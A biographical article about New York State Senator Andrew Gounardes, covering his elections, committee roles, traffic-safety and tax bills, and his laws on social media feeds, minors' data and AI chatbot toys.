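# Andrew Gounardes: New York State Senator and Sponsor of the RAISE Act

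## From Bay Ridge to the State Senate

Andrew Gounardes (born July 8, 1985) is an American lawyer and Democratic politician from Bay Ridge, a neighborhood in southwest Brooklyn. He has served in the New York State Senate, the upper house of the state legislature, since January 2019. Most of his bills concern traffic safety, taxes and family income, work, and children's use of technology. In 2025 he was the Senate sponsor of the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of the most advanced AI models.

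A state senator can influence AI policy because American states write binding rules for companies that do business within their borders, except where federal law overrides them. New York has about 20 million residents, and a large AI developer would be reluctant to give up that market to avoid a state law.

### Education and early jobs

Gounardes grew up in Bay Ridge and went to Fort Hamilton High School there. He earned a degree in political science at Hunter College, part of the City University of New York, and a law degree at George Washington University. Vote Smart, a nonprofit that compiles American politicians' biographies and voting records, lists him at Hunter from 2003 to 2006 and in law school from 2007 to 2010.

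The order of his first jobs is less clear. According to his official biography, the New York State Senate's *About Andrew Gounardes*, his "passion for public service" began when he was an aide to Vincent Gentile, then a member of the New York City Council. Other accounts place that job after law school, so in 2010 at the earliest. Vote Smart does not date it, but lists several posts from 2007, before law school: community liaison in the State Assembly, and junior staff work in the United States Senate. An older biography from the New York State Senate (2019) mentions Gentile first and then a job as a legislative aide for investigations in the US Senate, which Vote Smart dates to 2010. Gounardes may have worked for Gentile more than once.

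The record is clearer from 2011. Gounardes spent about a year as director of external affairs at the Citizens Committee for New York City, a nonprofit that supports neighborhood projects. In 2014 he became counsel to Eric Adams, then Brooklyn's borough president and later the city's mayor. According to his official biography, he held that job for five years. Vote Smart dates it from 2014 to 2019, which is roughly consistent because he took his Senate seat on January 1, 2019.

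He was also a trustee of the New York City Employees' Retirement System, one of the country's largest municipal pension funds. Neither biography gives dates for this role, but he took several short investment courses at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in 2015 and 2016, so he was probably on the board around then.

His local reputation came at least as much from unpaid work. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York on October 29, 2012, Gounardes and Justin Brannan founded Bay Ridge Cares, which prepared 25,000 hot meals for people affected by the storm. (Vote Smart dates his role there from 2013, perhaps because the relief effort became a standing organization only later.) Through the Riders Alliance, a transit advocacy group, he organized R line subway riders to demand better service and stations that disabled people could use. He also sat on the local community board, was president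 of the Bay Ridge Historical Society, and joined neighbors in a campaign for safer streets. He later spent much of his time as a senator on street safety.

### Winning District 22

Gounardes first ran for the Senate in 2012, at age 27, against Marty Golden, a Republican who had been a senator since 2003. District 22 then included Bay Ridge and other neighborhoods across southern Brooklyn, some of the more conservative parts of a heavily Democratic borough. Golden won by more than 10,000 votes.

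Barack Obama took 51.9% of the district's presidential vote on the same day that Gounardes took 42.2% of its state Senate vote, so many people must have crossed party lines to vote for both Obama and Golden. The usual explanation is that Golden was well known and good at helping constituents with their problems. He won 69% of the vote in 2014 and ran unopposed in 2016.

| Election | District | Opponent | Gounardes | Opponent's vote |
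|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 general | 22 | Marty Golden (R) | 28,243 (42.2%) | 38,584 (57.7%) |
| 2018 primary | 22 | Ross Barkan (D) | 9,007 (57.1%) | 6,616 (41.9%) |
| 2018 general | 22 | Marty Golden (R) | 33,507 (50.9%) | 32,236 (49.0%) |
| 2020 general | 22 | Vito Bruno (R) | 51,565 (51.8%) | 47,830 (48.1%) |
| 2022 primary | 26 | David Yassky (D) | 18,353 (65.3%) | 9,614 (34.2%) |
| 2022 general | 26 | Brian Fox (R) | 69,976 (79.1%) | 17,767 (20.0%) |
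| 2024 general | 26 | Vito LaBella (R) | 91,407 (78.5%) | 24,639 (21.2%) |

By 2018 Golden looked beatable. Press reports in 2017 and 2018 focused on his unpaid parking tickets, his misuse of an official parking placard, and an accusation that he had impersonated a police officer to get through red lights. Gounardes had already campaigned on a related issue, speed cameras near schools. Democrats around the country were also unusually motivated in 2018, a midterm year under a Republican president. Gounardes beat the journalist Ross Barkan in the Democratic primary in September, then beat Golden in November by 1,271 votes.

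Turnout appears to have mattered more than the driving stories. Golden received almost 9,000 more votes in 2018 than in 2014, the previous midterm, but he lost because the Democratic candidate's total more than tripled, from 10,633 to 33,507. He received about 6,300 fewer votes than in 2012, a presidential year with about the same turnout as 2018, so some of his old supporters probably did desert him or stay home. The larger change was a surge of voters who had skipped the 2014 election.

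The same election gave Democrats control of the Senate, and Gounardes has served in the majority ever since. The majority decides which bills come to a vote.

His first re-election was nearly as close. Donald Trump carried District 22 in 2020 with 50.4% to Joe Biden's 48.1%, and the Republican candidate for State Senate, Vito Bruno, led until election workers counted the absentee ballots. Gounardes declared victory with fewer than 2,000 votes left to count. His staff put his share of the absentee vote at about 71%, according to the Brooklyn Reporter's *Gounardes declares victory over Bruno in State Senate race* (2020), while Bruno was still telling supporters that he was officially ahead. Gounardes won by 3,735 votes. He ran nearly four points ahead of Biden in the district, after running almost ten points behind his party's presidential candidate there in 2012.

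### The move to District 26

Gounardes won Senate District 22 in 2018 and represented it until the end of 2022. New boundaries took effect with the 2022 election and gave him a very different constituency, District 26, which he has represented since January 2023.

Gounardes's new district kept Bay Ridge and Dyker Heights but lost Bensonhurst, Bath Beach, Gravesend, Gerritsen Beach, Manhattan Beach and Marine Park. It gained neighborhoods to the north, along the Brooklyn waterfront and inland from it, including Sunset Park, Red Hook, Park Slope, Carroll Gardens, Brooklyn Heights and Downtown Brooklyn. The old district's residents were about 56% white, 27% Asian, 13% Hispanic and 1% Black, according to 2017 figures. The new district's are roughly 50% white, 18% Asian, 24% Hispanic and 9% Black, according to the 2020 census.

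The political change was larger than the demographic one. Trump had narrowly carried the old district in both 2016 and 2020, but the Democratic presidential candidate won the new one by 54 points in 2024. Gounardes also did better in the new district. The Brooklyn Reporter's *Gounardes beats Fox in new Senate district* (2022) put him at close to 79% on election night, and his share was about the same in 2024. On November 3, 2026, he won another two-year term, defeating the Republican Tom Stanten.

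A Republican is now very unlikely to take the seat from Gounardes, so he no longer has to win over people who vote for Republican presidential candidates, as he did in 2018 and 2020. The main risk to him is a challenge from another Democrat. The one serious attempt so far came in August 2022, when David Yassky, a former City Council member, won about a third of the primary vote. Gounardes's bills have become more ambitious in recent years. The safer seat and his greater seniority could each help explain this, and their effects can't be separated using the election results.

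### Committee posts and the change of Senate leader

In the New York Senate, the majority leader appoints committee chairs. A chair can hold public hearings and largely controls which bills the committee votes on. A bill the chair declines to take up usually goes no further.

The first committee Gounardes chaired was Civil Service and Pensions, which handles bills on the rules for government jobs and on public workers' retirement benefits. The post suited a former pension trustee and was useful to a new senator who had won by 1,271 votes. State law governs even the pensions of New York City employees, so public-sector unions deal regularly with the chair.

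By April 2024 he had moved to the Budget and Revenue Committee, which he still chairs. Despite its name, the committee deals only with taxes and other state revenue. Spending is handled by the Finance Committee, where Vote Smart lists Gounardes as an ordinary member. As chair he can advance tax bills, hold up others and argue for particular taxes or credits when the Senate prepares its position on the budget. Neither chairmanship gave him authority over AI bills, so he has had to work on them as a sponsor, persuading colleagues who run other committees.

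Andrea Stewart-Cousins, the majority leader throughout Gounardes's time in the Senate, died on November 27, 2026. Lombardo (2026), in *Mike Gianaris remembers Andrea Stewart-Cousins*, notes that she and her deputy Gianaris had led the Senate Democrats together for more than a decade. Gianaris, who was also in the leadership when Gounardes arrived, had retired that August.

Within a week Shelley Mayer of Yonkers, who chaired the Education Committee, had the votes to succeed Andrea Stewart-Cousins. Campbell (2026), in *Shelley Mayer, a Yonkers Democrat, set to be NY's next Senate Majority*, names Jamaal Bailey, Zellnor Myrie and Jose Serrano as the other senators who sought the job, but not Gounardes. Campbell's sources expected Serrano to stay on as deputy leader and Bailey to get a leadership role. They mentioned no role for Gounardes, who remained chair of Budget and Revenue. The full Senate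 will formally elect Mayer in January 2027, according to Roy (2026), in *Shelley Mayer to lead State Senate, succeeding Andrea Stewart-Cousins*. She can then reassign committee chairs, and some reshuffling is likely because the Education Committee will need a new one.

Mayer will lead a much larger majority than the one Gounardes joined. Democrats won 48 of the 63 seats in November. Campbell's figure for January is 47, presumably because Stewart-Cousins's seat will be vacant until a special election.

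### How a New York bill becomes law

In practice, a bill needs a prime sponsor in both the Senate and the Assembly, the lower house, because both chambers have to pass the same text. The prime sponsor introduces the bill and is responsible for moving it through the chamber. Each version goes first to a committee, sometimes to a second one if it would cost money, and then to the floor if the chamber's leaders agree. Passage takes 32 votes in the Senate and 76 in the 150-member Assembly.

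A bill that has passed only one house is still far from becoming law. Senators can vote for a popular bill knowing that the Assembly will never take it up, and a sponsor can announce Senate passage of the same bill several years in a row. The regular session is also short. In 2026 it ran from January 7 to June 4. Unfinished bills expire at the end of each two-year legislature, so Gounardes must reintroduce in January 2027 any bills he still had pending at the end of 2026.

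After a bill passes both houses, it goes to the governor, often months later. Legislators commonly pass a bill in June and send it in the autumn or in December. For most of the year, the governor then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 42 votes in the Senate. Democrats fell one short of that number in the 2024 elections and will have it again in January. But overrides are rare in New York, and the governor's power comes mainly from bargaining over a bill before signing it.

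That bargaining often ends in a chapter amendment, so called because New York numbers each new law as a "chapter". A governor who accepts a bill's purpose but dislikes its terms can sign it on the understanding that the legislature will pass an agreed follow-up bill early the next year. For several weeks, the law on the books may therefore differ from both what the sponsor wanted and the agreed version. The RAISE Act was signed on such an understanding, so anyone judging its sponsor's success has to look at the amended text as well as the bill that passed in June.

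The other way to change the law is through the budget. The state's fiscal year starts on April 1, and the governor's budget bills can change policy as well as set spending. The governor, the Assembly speaker and the Senate majority leader, known in Albany as the "three people in the room", negotiate the final terms in private. Campbell and Misdary (2026), in *NY Senate Leader Andrea Stewart-Cousins' death leaves Dems scrambling to figure out*, describe them as the lead negotiators on the most significant legislation.

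A rank-and-file senator's idea can become law through the state budget without passing as a separate bill, and most tax measures, the subject of Gounardes's committee, are enacted this way. This makes credit hard to assign, because the talks over the budget are private and budget bills come from the governor and have no prime sponsor. *About Senator Gounardes*, his office's own account, credits him with "a key role in budget negotiations", which is plausible for a committee chair but hard to confirm.

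## Traffic safety, taxes and work

Gounardes's best-known traffic bill failed in 2025, but a narrower version became law through the budget in 2026. The first version would have covered about 150,000 cars in New York City, and the law covers roughly a tenth of that. The state adopted the governor's smaller child tax credit instead of the one Gounardes proposed. His bill protecting freelance workers became law largely intact.

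### Speed and red-light cameras

New York City's speed cameras photograph cars going more than 10 miles per hour over the limit near schools, and the city mails the owner a $50 ticket. The ticket adds no points to the owner's license, because a camera identifies the car and not the driver. The city needs the state's permission to run the cameras, and the permission expires every few years, so legislators from across the state vote on whether to renew it.

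Gounardes sponsored the 2019 law that raised the number of school zones with cameras from 140 to 750. In 2022 he sponsored the bill that let the cameras run around the clock. The Senate passed it 51–12, with opponents calling the cameras a "money grab", according to Streetsblog NYC (2022). By then the bill had lost its toughest provisions: rising fines for repeat offenders, notices to their insurers, and a 90-day registration suspension for cars with several tickets.

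He also sponsored the law that raised the limit on red-light cameras from 150 intersections to 600. In January 2026, the city announced that it would activate hundreds more. Gounardes said that "decades of data" prove the cameras save lives. The city's transportation department has reported drops of about 73% in red-light running at intersections with cameras and about 94% in speeding at speed-camera sites. Those figures are good evidence that drivers behave better in front of a camera, but weaker evidence about deaths across the city, partly because the city tends to put cameras where driving is worst, and some of those places would have improved anyway.

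A $50 ticket also does little to deter an owner who is willing to keep paying. Streetsblog found that a Staten Island police officer had collected 547 speed and red-light camera violations since 2022.

### Stop Super Speeders

The Stop Super Speeders Act would make owners like that one install a speed limiter, which stops a car from going more than a set amount above the posted limit but still lets the driver get to work. Gounardes argues that this works better than taking away a license, since many people drive without one. Streetsblog counted nearly 300 people killed by unlicensed drivers on the city's streets from 2021 to 2024.

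The first version, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the vehicle and traffic law* (2025), required a limiter after six speed-camera tickets or six red-light tickets in a year. Streetsblog NYC (2025) reported that the Senate Transportation Committee approved an amended bill with two "no" votes out of 13. In June, an overnight amendment raised the threshold to 16 speed-camera tickets and stopped counting red-light tickets. The later text is in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S4045B* (2025), and the law that passed is in its *Installation and operation of intelligent speed assistance devices* (2026).

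| | First version, January 2025 | Senate version, June 2025 | City pilot, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera tickets in 12 months | 6 speed or 6 red-light | 16 speed | 16 speed |
| License points for speeding | 11 in 24 months | 11 in 18 months | Not counted |
| Where it applies | Statewide | Statewide | New York City |
| Penalty for ignoring an order | Misdemeanor | Misdemeanor | $1,500–$2,500 fine, then suspended registration |
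| Car with ten speed-camera tickets | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Take a car with ten speed-camera tickets in a year. Its owner owes $500 in fines. Under the first version, the sixth ticket would have triggered an order to install a limiter. Under the law as it stands, the owner can collect five more tickets and still drive without one. (The Senate version might have caught the same driver through license points, but only if police officers had also been writing speeding tickets.)

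Sohn reported in *State Senate Guts ‘Super Speeder Bill’ To Protect Reckless Drivers* that 152,928 cars received at least six speed-camera tickets in the year to May 2025, and 17,084 received at least 16. The amendment therefore excluded 89% of the cars that the speed-camera rule would have covered.

Gounardes told Sohn that the change would "help us move the bill". Some legislators thought six tickets was too few. Michael Novakhov, a Republican Assembly member from Brooklyn, said that "any driver can get much more than six". Gounardes also wanted to work out the program's problems on a small group before expanding it. He cited a city finding that cars above the 16-ticket threshold are twice as likely to be in a crash that kills or severely injures someone.

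That finding supports starting with those cars, but it is a weak argument for leaving out the cars with six to 15 tickets, which are roughly eight times as numerous. If those in the smaller group carry twice an ordinary car's risk, the larger group would account for just as many extra severe crashes even if each of its cars were only 13% riskier than an ordinary car. The practical argument for starting with fewer cars seems stronger, because ordering limiters for 150,000 cars in the first year could easily have gone wrong and discredited the idea.

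Two fatal crashes show how the higher threshold can miss dangerous drivers or reach them too late. Gounardes and Emily Gallagher, the bill's Assembly sponsor, opened their case for it in *Serial speeders are killing New Yorkers. It's time to slow them down* with the death of Xiaohong Chen in Dyker Heights. The truck that hit her had received seven speed-camera tickets in the previous year, enough for the first version of the bill but far too few for the one that passed. The other crash killed Natasha Saada and two of her daughters in March 2025. That driver received a sixth ticket five months before the crash and a sixteenth only two days before, which left too little time to order and install a limiter.

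The Senate passed the bill 44–15 on June 12, 2025, as Brooklyn Paper reported, but the Assembly never voted on it. Governor Kathy Hochul then put a version in her 2026 budget, and the legislature passed the final text that May. It authorizes New York City to create a pilot program by passing its own law. The state law takes effect on May 26, 2027, and expires on July 1, 2032. It exempts government vehicles, taxis and business vehicles that several workers share. An owner who gets an order must fit limiters to all their other cars too. The first order lasts a year, and a fourth has no fixed end date.

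Most owners will have to pay. The devices cost about $150 to install and $4 a day to run, according to an April 2026 *New York Times* article excerpted on Senator Gounardes's news page. That comes to about $1,610 per car in the first year. The city must waive the cost for owners who can't afford it, and the law presumes that anyone with a household income up to twice the federal poverty level can't.

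At those prices, the minimum fine for refusing, $1,500, is less than the cost of complying, so the main deterrent has to be the suspension of the car's registration. But some people will drive anyway, which is the problem Gounardes sees in license suspensions. It is also unclear whether a police officer at a traffic stop will be able to tell that a car should have a limiter. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Stop Super Speeders Act Included in State Budget* (2026), Gounardes acknowledged the enforcement gap by calling for "clear accountability measures" to make sure drivers install the devices.

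The best local evidence that limiters work comes from a trial in 500 of the city's own vehicles. Speeding fell by 64% compared with control groups, according to *New York mandates ISA for "super-speeders"* by Global NCAP, a car-safety organization that campaigns for the technology. The pilot will be a much harder test, because someone with 16 tickets may have far more reason to tamper with a limiter than a city employee driving their employer's car. The city has to report on the pilot's effect on speeding and crashes by July 2028.

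The city still has to pass its law. A bill to set up the program was moving through the City Council in October 2026, with a launch planned for 2027, according to *Super-Speeder Law Takes One Big Leap Forward* (Sussman, 2026). Kuntzman (2026) complained in *Cycle of Rage* that a majority of members had yet to sign on by late November. The Council's speaker, Julie Menin, has since backed the bill, according to *Speaker Menin Gets Behind Effort to Rein in ‘Super Speeders’* (Robbins, 2026). Her support makes passage much more likely.

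### A bigger child tax credit

Gounardes's main tax proposal, the Working Families Tax Credit, would pay parents up to $1,600 a year for each child under 18. It would replace the Empire State Child Credit, then worth up to $330 a child, and the state's earned income credit, which tops up the wages of low-paid workers. Families with no earnings would get the full amount. Once fully in place, the state would pay the credit in four installments a year, and the amount would rise with inflation.

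In January 2025 Hochul proposed a smaller expansion of the existing child credit, to $1,000 for children under four and $500 for those aged four to 16. A family with children aged two and eight would receive $1,500 a year under her plan and $3,200 under Gounardes's.

The gap between the two plans is smaller than it looks. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the tax law* (2025) would have started his credit at $550 a child and raised it to $1,600 only in the fifth year. In the first year the same family would have received $1,100 from it, less than from the governor's plan at full size. His plan would also have phased out the earned income credit for these families, while hers kept it. The table below adds the earned income credit to the governor's side, using 2025 federal rules for a married couple and leaving out inflation adjustments and smaller tax changes.

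| Couple's income | Governor's plan plus earned income credit | Gounardes's credit in year five |
|---|---|---|
| No earnings | $1,500 | $3,200 |
| $25,000 | about $3,650 | $3,200 |
| $50,000 | about $2,400 | $3,200 |
| $110,000 | $1,500 | $2,000 |
| $170,000 | about $500 | $800 |

Gounardes's plan helps parents with no earnings the most, while a couple earning $25,000 could do slightly better under the governor's. But Immigration Research Initiative's *The Working Families Tax Credit*, which argues for his plan, points out that hers would have lasted only three years. The group estimated that his credit would reach 23% of the state's taxpayers, compared with 17% for hers.

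Gounardes projected that his credit would cut child poverty by 18%, according to BTPM's *Is Hochul's child tax credit enough?* (2025). Supporters pointed out that the governor's advisory council on child poverty had recommended $1,500 for every child up to 17. Both chambers included his full plan in their budget proposals that March, but the final budget contained the governor's version. His campaign may have helped her get that much through, though there is no good way to tell. His own bill went back to the Senate's Budget and Revenue Committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50. He chairs that committee, so the obstacles are presumably the cost and the governor.

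### Tax breaks and startup shares

Gounardes has also looked for ways to pay for such programs. His January 2025 report, *Gold Bars, Private Jets and Racehorses*, lists state tax breaks worth $2.836 billion a year that he considers hard to justify. The breaks for jets and racehorses account for only $12 million. About half the total comes from the sales tax exemption for large purchases of gold and other precious metals ($601 million) and deductions for charitable giving (more than $860 million).

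Nathan Gusdorf, who runs the Fiscal Policy Institute, said the report exposed some of the "most egregious policy failures" in the state's tax law. His institute generally favors higher taxes on the wealthy. Repeal would probably raise less than the listed amounts, because people can buy gold bars in another state and some donors would give less to charity without the deduction.

In 2026 Gounardes proposed ending a state tax break that matters much more to the technology industry. Federal law lets founders, early employees and investors exclude large gains from tax when they sell shares they have held for several years in qualifying small companies. New York exempts those gains too, because its income tax starts from the federal definition of income. Under his proposal, a New Yorker would owe the state roughly $1 million on a $10 million gain.

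Senator Gounardes called the exemption "a tax avoidance tool that mostly benefits corporate investors", in a post that the *Wall Street Journal* quoted in March 2026. The *Journal* reported that tech founders and investors were organizing against what they saw as a capital-gains tax increase. The usual argument against such a tax is that founders take big risks for years on low pay, and can move before they sell. California has taxed these gains for more than a decade and still has the country's largest startup industry, so a startup industry can survive the tax. But founders have less reason to stay in New York than in Silicon Valley, and the state could lose a lot of revenue if a few very rich people left.

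### Paying freelancers on time

The Freelance Isn't Free Act applies the same basic approach to work by putting a few specific duties on the party with more power. Employees in New York could already complain to the state about unpaid wages, but a freelancer with an unpaid invoice usually had to sue, which often costs more than the invoice is worth.

The law covers freelance work worth at least $800, counting all jobs for the same client over 120 days. A photographer who does four $250 shoots for a magazine in that time is covered. The client must provide a written contract that lists the work, the pay and the payment date. If the contract has no date, the client must pay within 30 days after the work is finished. Once the work has begun, the client can't demand a discount in exchange for paying on time. The client also can't punish a freelancer for complaining.

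Freelancers who don't get paid can sue for double damages or complain to the state attorney general. Double damages make smaller claims worth a lawyer's time. The law doesn't cover some occupations, including lawyers, doctors and construction contractors.

New York City had enforced similar rules since 2017, and Gounardes sought to extend them to the rest of the state. Hochul vetoed his first bill in December 2022 and signed a second in November 2023. A chapter amendment then moved enforcement from the state's Labor Department to the attorney general, and the law took effect in August 2024. Unlike the original threshold in Stop Super Speeders, the contract and payment rules remained intact after negotiations.

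### Other major bills

Gounardes's other bills cover subjects ranging from immigration to college admissions. One, now law, requires high school seniors to complete the FAFSA, the federal application for student financial aid, or formally opt out. In late 2025, Gounardes asked the state's education commissioner whether schools were complying. He sent figures showing that only 68% of the state's graduating seniors completed the form in the law's first year, a 3% increase.

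The table gives the latest reported stage of each bill as of December 2026.

| Bill | What it would do, or does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| New York for All Act | Limit state and local help with federal immigration enforcement | Introduced; no reported signing, though leaders backed a related package in May 2026 |
| Faith-Based Affordable Housing Act | Make it easier to build affordable housing on religious groups' land | Introduced; still a proposal in October 2026 |
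| Universal FAFSA | Require seniors to complete the aid form or opt out | Signed; in effect |
| Ban on legacy admissions | Stop colleges from favoring the children of alumni | Introduced; no reported signing |
| CREEP Act | Let stalking victims get a civil order of protection against someone outside their family or relationships | Passed both houses in June 2026; no reported signing |
| Consumer Debt Uniformity Act | Give more protection to people sued over consumer debts | Passed one house (Senate) in June 2026 |
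| Sexual assault evidence kits | Keep evidence for longer and improve tracking | Signed by June 2026 |

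## Rules for social media and children's technology

Social media companies use machine learning to choose what each user sees, so Gounardes was already writing rules for a kind of AI when he introduced two bills on children's technology in October 2023. Both are now law, and he has since applied the same idea to warning labels, toys and schools.

These measures address a different kind of harm than the RAISE Act does. The version of that bill that passed in June 2025 concerned single disasters that cause at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Lost sleep and compulsive scrolling do far less damage to any one person, but they are common and already happening. Legislators can study them, try a rule and change it if it fails, which may not be possible after a disaster.

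| Measure | Who has the duty | What triggers it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE for Kids Act | Platforms where users spend at least 20% of their time on addictive feeds | Showing such a feed to a New York user, or sending a minor overnight notifications about it | Signed June 2024; binds companies from January 25, 2027 |
| Child Data Protection Act | Operators of websites, apps and connected devices | Knowing that a user is under 18, or running a service aimed at minors | Signed June 2024; in force since June 20, 2025 |
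| Warning labels | Platforms that rely on addictive feeds, autoplay or infinite scroll | A user whom the platform has not reasonably found to be over 17 | Signed December 2025; starts January 1, 2027 |
| Chatbot toy moratorium | Makers, distributors and sellers | A toy with a built-in AI chatbot | Signed November 2026; starts February 22, 2027 |
| FOCUS Act | Schools and education technology companies | Giving students devices, or offering products to a school district | Introduced August 2026 |

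### What counts as an addictive feed

The New York State Senate's *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids act* (2023) defines a feed as "addictive" if it selects or ranks other people's posts using information about the user or the user's device. The definition doesn't require proof that the feed addicts anyone, and it excludes search results, private messages and posts from accounts the user follows, as long as the platform doesn't use other personal information to rank them.

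A 15-year-old can see posts from the accounts she follows, newest first, and can search for dance videos and watch them. But the platform needs a parent's permission to use how long she spent on one video to choose the next. It also needs permission to send her notifications about the feed between midnight and 6 a.m. If the parent refuses, the platform can't block her, charge her more or otherwise give her a worse service. The rules give parents no additional access to her account.

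The law left the details to the state attorney general, Letitia James, and the waiting period before it took effect would begin only once she had issued rules. Governor Hochul signed the law on June 20, 2024, according to FastDemocracy's *Establishes the Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids act*, and James announced the final rules on July 28, 2026. Gounardes's best-known law on social media has therefore not yet restricted any feeds.

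### Checking ages

A platform must establish that a user is an adult before showing them an addictive feed without a parent's consent. According to the law firm ZwillGen's summary, *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), a platform can estimate age from something like a selfie, infer it from other information such as a validated email address, or verify it against an official document. An accredited outside tester must certify each method every year.

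The rules also limit how often a method can mistake a minor for an adult. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* lists the limits, which loosen as children approach 18:

| Age | Largest share who may pass as adults |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | 0.1% |
| 8–13 | 1% |
| 14–15 | 2% |
| 16 | 8% |
| 17 | 15% |

Up to 150 of every 1,000 17-year-olds who take a check could therefore pass, and the platform could treat them as adults until it learned otherwise. That seems a sensible compromise, because a selfie can't reliably distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, and a stricter limit would push platforms toward demanding identity documents from everyone.

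A minor who wants the personalized feed starts the consent process. The platform must explain that the law requires a parent's permission and get the minor's agreement before contacting the parent. It must then tell the parent that the child can use the service without the feed.

### What companies can do with minors' data

The Child Data Protection Act covers far more companies because its coverage doesn't depend on whether a service uses feeds. It applies when a company knows that a user is under 18 or when its service is aimed mainly at minors. For children 12 and under, it follows the federal children's privacy law, which generally requires a parent's consent. For those aged 13 to 17, according to the text on FindLaw, a company can use personal data without asking for consent only where strictly necessary for listed purposes. These include providing what the user requested, fixing errors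 and stopping fraud, but not advertising.

For anything else, the company needs the teenager's own informed consent. The request must make refusing the most prominent option, and a company that is refused can't ask again during the following calendar year. Buying or selling a minor's data is illegal, with an exception that protects some outside companies. A company that learns a user is a minor has 30 days to delete any data it has no legal ground to keep.

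The bill became looser in one respect and stricter in another before it became law. An earlier draft, the New York State Senate's *New York child data protection act* (2023), gave companies 14 days to delete data, less time than the law allows. Unlike the draft, the law excludes research and development from "internal business operations", so a company must ask permission before using a 15-year-old's personal data to develop new products, presumably including AI models.

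The two laws differ on who can consent for a teenager. A 15-year-old can agree to let a company use her data for advertising but can't turn on a personalized feed without a parent's consent. One possible justification is that she decides about her data once and can think it over, while she needs self-control every time she opens an app with a personalized feed. The SAFE for Kids Act is based on the premise that children have less self-control than adults.

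The attorney general enforces both laws, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation, and neither gives parents a right to sue. The maximum fine depends on how courts count violations. If they count one violation per child, a platform that illegally showed feeds to 100,000 minors would face up to $500 million.

### Free speech

The main opponent of the SAFE for Kids Act has been NetChoice, a trade group that represents companies including Meta, Snap and X. Both parties supported the bills, and 31 Democrats and nine Republicans sponsored the data bill. When Hochul signed the SAFE for Kids Act, NetChoice said that it would force websites to "censor all content" unless visitors showed identification. That claim was wrong, because the law leaves every post available to minors and requires the attorney general to allow at least one method of checking age that doesn't rely solely on a government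 ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the platform.

NetChoice has a better argument about editorial choice. Deciding which posts to show, and in what order, resembles a newspaper editor's work, which the First Amendment protects. NetChoice sued in federal court in New York on November 23, 2026, asking a judge to block enforcement (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules*, 2026). The case is pending, and the rules become binding about two months after the filing date.

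Gounardes had answered this argument two years earlier, after the Supreme Court decided *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about Florida and Texas laws. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes* (2024), he called the ruling a "crucial, unexpected win" and said that New York's laws "don't regulate viewpoint or speech at all". He is right about viewpoint, because the feed law works the same way whatever a post is about. His claim about speech is less secure. The Court's majority treated a platform's enforcement of its own content standards as protected expression, but expressly left open the status of feeds that respond only to users' behavior. New York's law mostly concerns feeds of that kind, so *Moody* left his claim about speech largely unresolved.

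Later rulings have been more favorable to him. In a case about a law much like New York's, the federal appeals court that covers California held that NetChoice had failed to show that algorithmic feeds are protected expression, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*. The decision doesn't bind judges in New York, though, and technology companies have since brought a new challenge in California. NetChoice also cites injunctions it has won against other state laws. New York's feed rules seem more likely than not to survive, but I wouldn't assume they will.

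### Privacy and evidence of harm

Age checks put adults' privacy at risk, and limits on what companies may do with the data reduce that risk but don't remove it. NetChoice warns in *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* that "every user must first hand over sensitive identifying information", which hackers could steal. That overstates the requirement, since an adult who is happy with a chronological feed needs no check, but most adults use personalized feeds and would face one.

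The statute allows companies to use age-check information only to determine age, and requires them to delete it immediately unless another law requires them to keep it. But the rules require platforms to keep some records for at least five years, including how and when each user's age was confirmed, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. These records are much less dangerous than stored passport scans, but they still contain information about each user.

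EPIC (2025), a privacy group, suggested that platforms could collect less user data by turning addictive feeds off for everyone and checking the age only of people who ask to turn them on. This fits the wording of the law. Platforms have a reason to dislike it, because many adults might never ask.

The evidence of harm is the weakest part of the case. Gounardes says "the research is clear" about a "disturbing link" between prolonged social media use and depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts among the young. The bill's statement of purpose compares the association among girls with those for binge drinking and hard drugs. But an association can also arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. Masnick and Gellis argue more broadly in *Netchoice stories* that courts and legislators have ignored substantial evidence pointing the other way.

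Research linking total time on social media to problems also doesn't show that personalized ranking causes them, or that a chronological feed would fix them. Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group, quotes pediatricians who support the rules and emphasize sleep and time with other people. By that reasoning, the overnight limit on notifications may have a firmer basis than the feed rule, which gets most of the attention.

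### Warning labels

Gounardes's next major social media law requires platforms to show users a mental health warning. His bill, the New York State Senate's *New York Senate Bill S04505* (2025), notes that Vivek Murthy, then the US Surgeon General, called for such labels in June 2024. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025. It covers autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, and infinite scroll, as well as personalized feeds. Platforms must show the warning by default, even when they don't know a user's age.

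NetChoice also sued over the warning law, on November 13, 2026. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, objects to "state-scripted" messages. This objection is stronger against the warning law than against the feed rules, because the warning law makes companies deliver the state's message. A judge has already blocked a similar measure in Colorado, as Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* noted. American courts give states more freedom to require warnings that are factual and uncontroversial, so doubts about the research could matter more in this case than in the feed case.

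The 2026 state budget then added Safe By Design provisions, named for the idea of building protections for children into a product from the start. As with other budget measures, it is hard to establish how much of the credit belongs to Gounardes.

### A five-year ban on chatbot toys

Gounardes moved from restricting a feature to banning a product when he and Assembly member Rebecca Kassay sponsored a five-year moratorium on toys with built-in AI chatbots. These toys include stuffed animals and dolls that use the internet to hold conversations. The moratorium has no exception for parental consent, and companies don't need to check ages because the toys are by definition for children.

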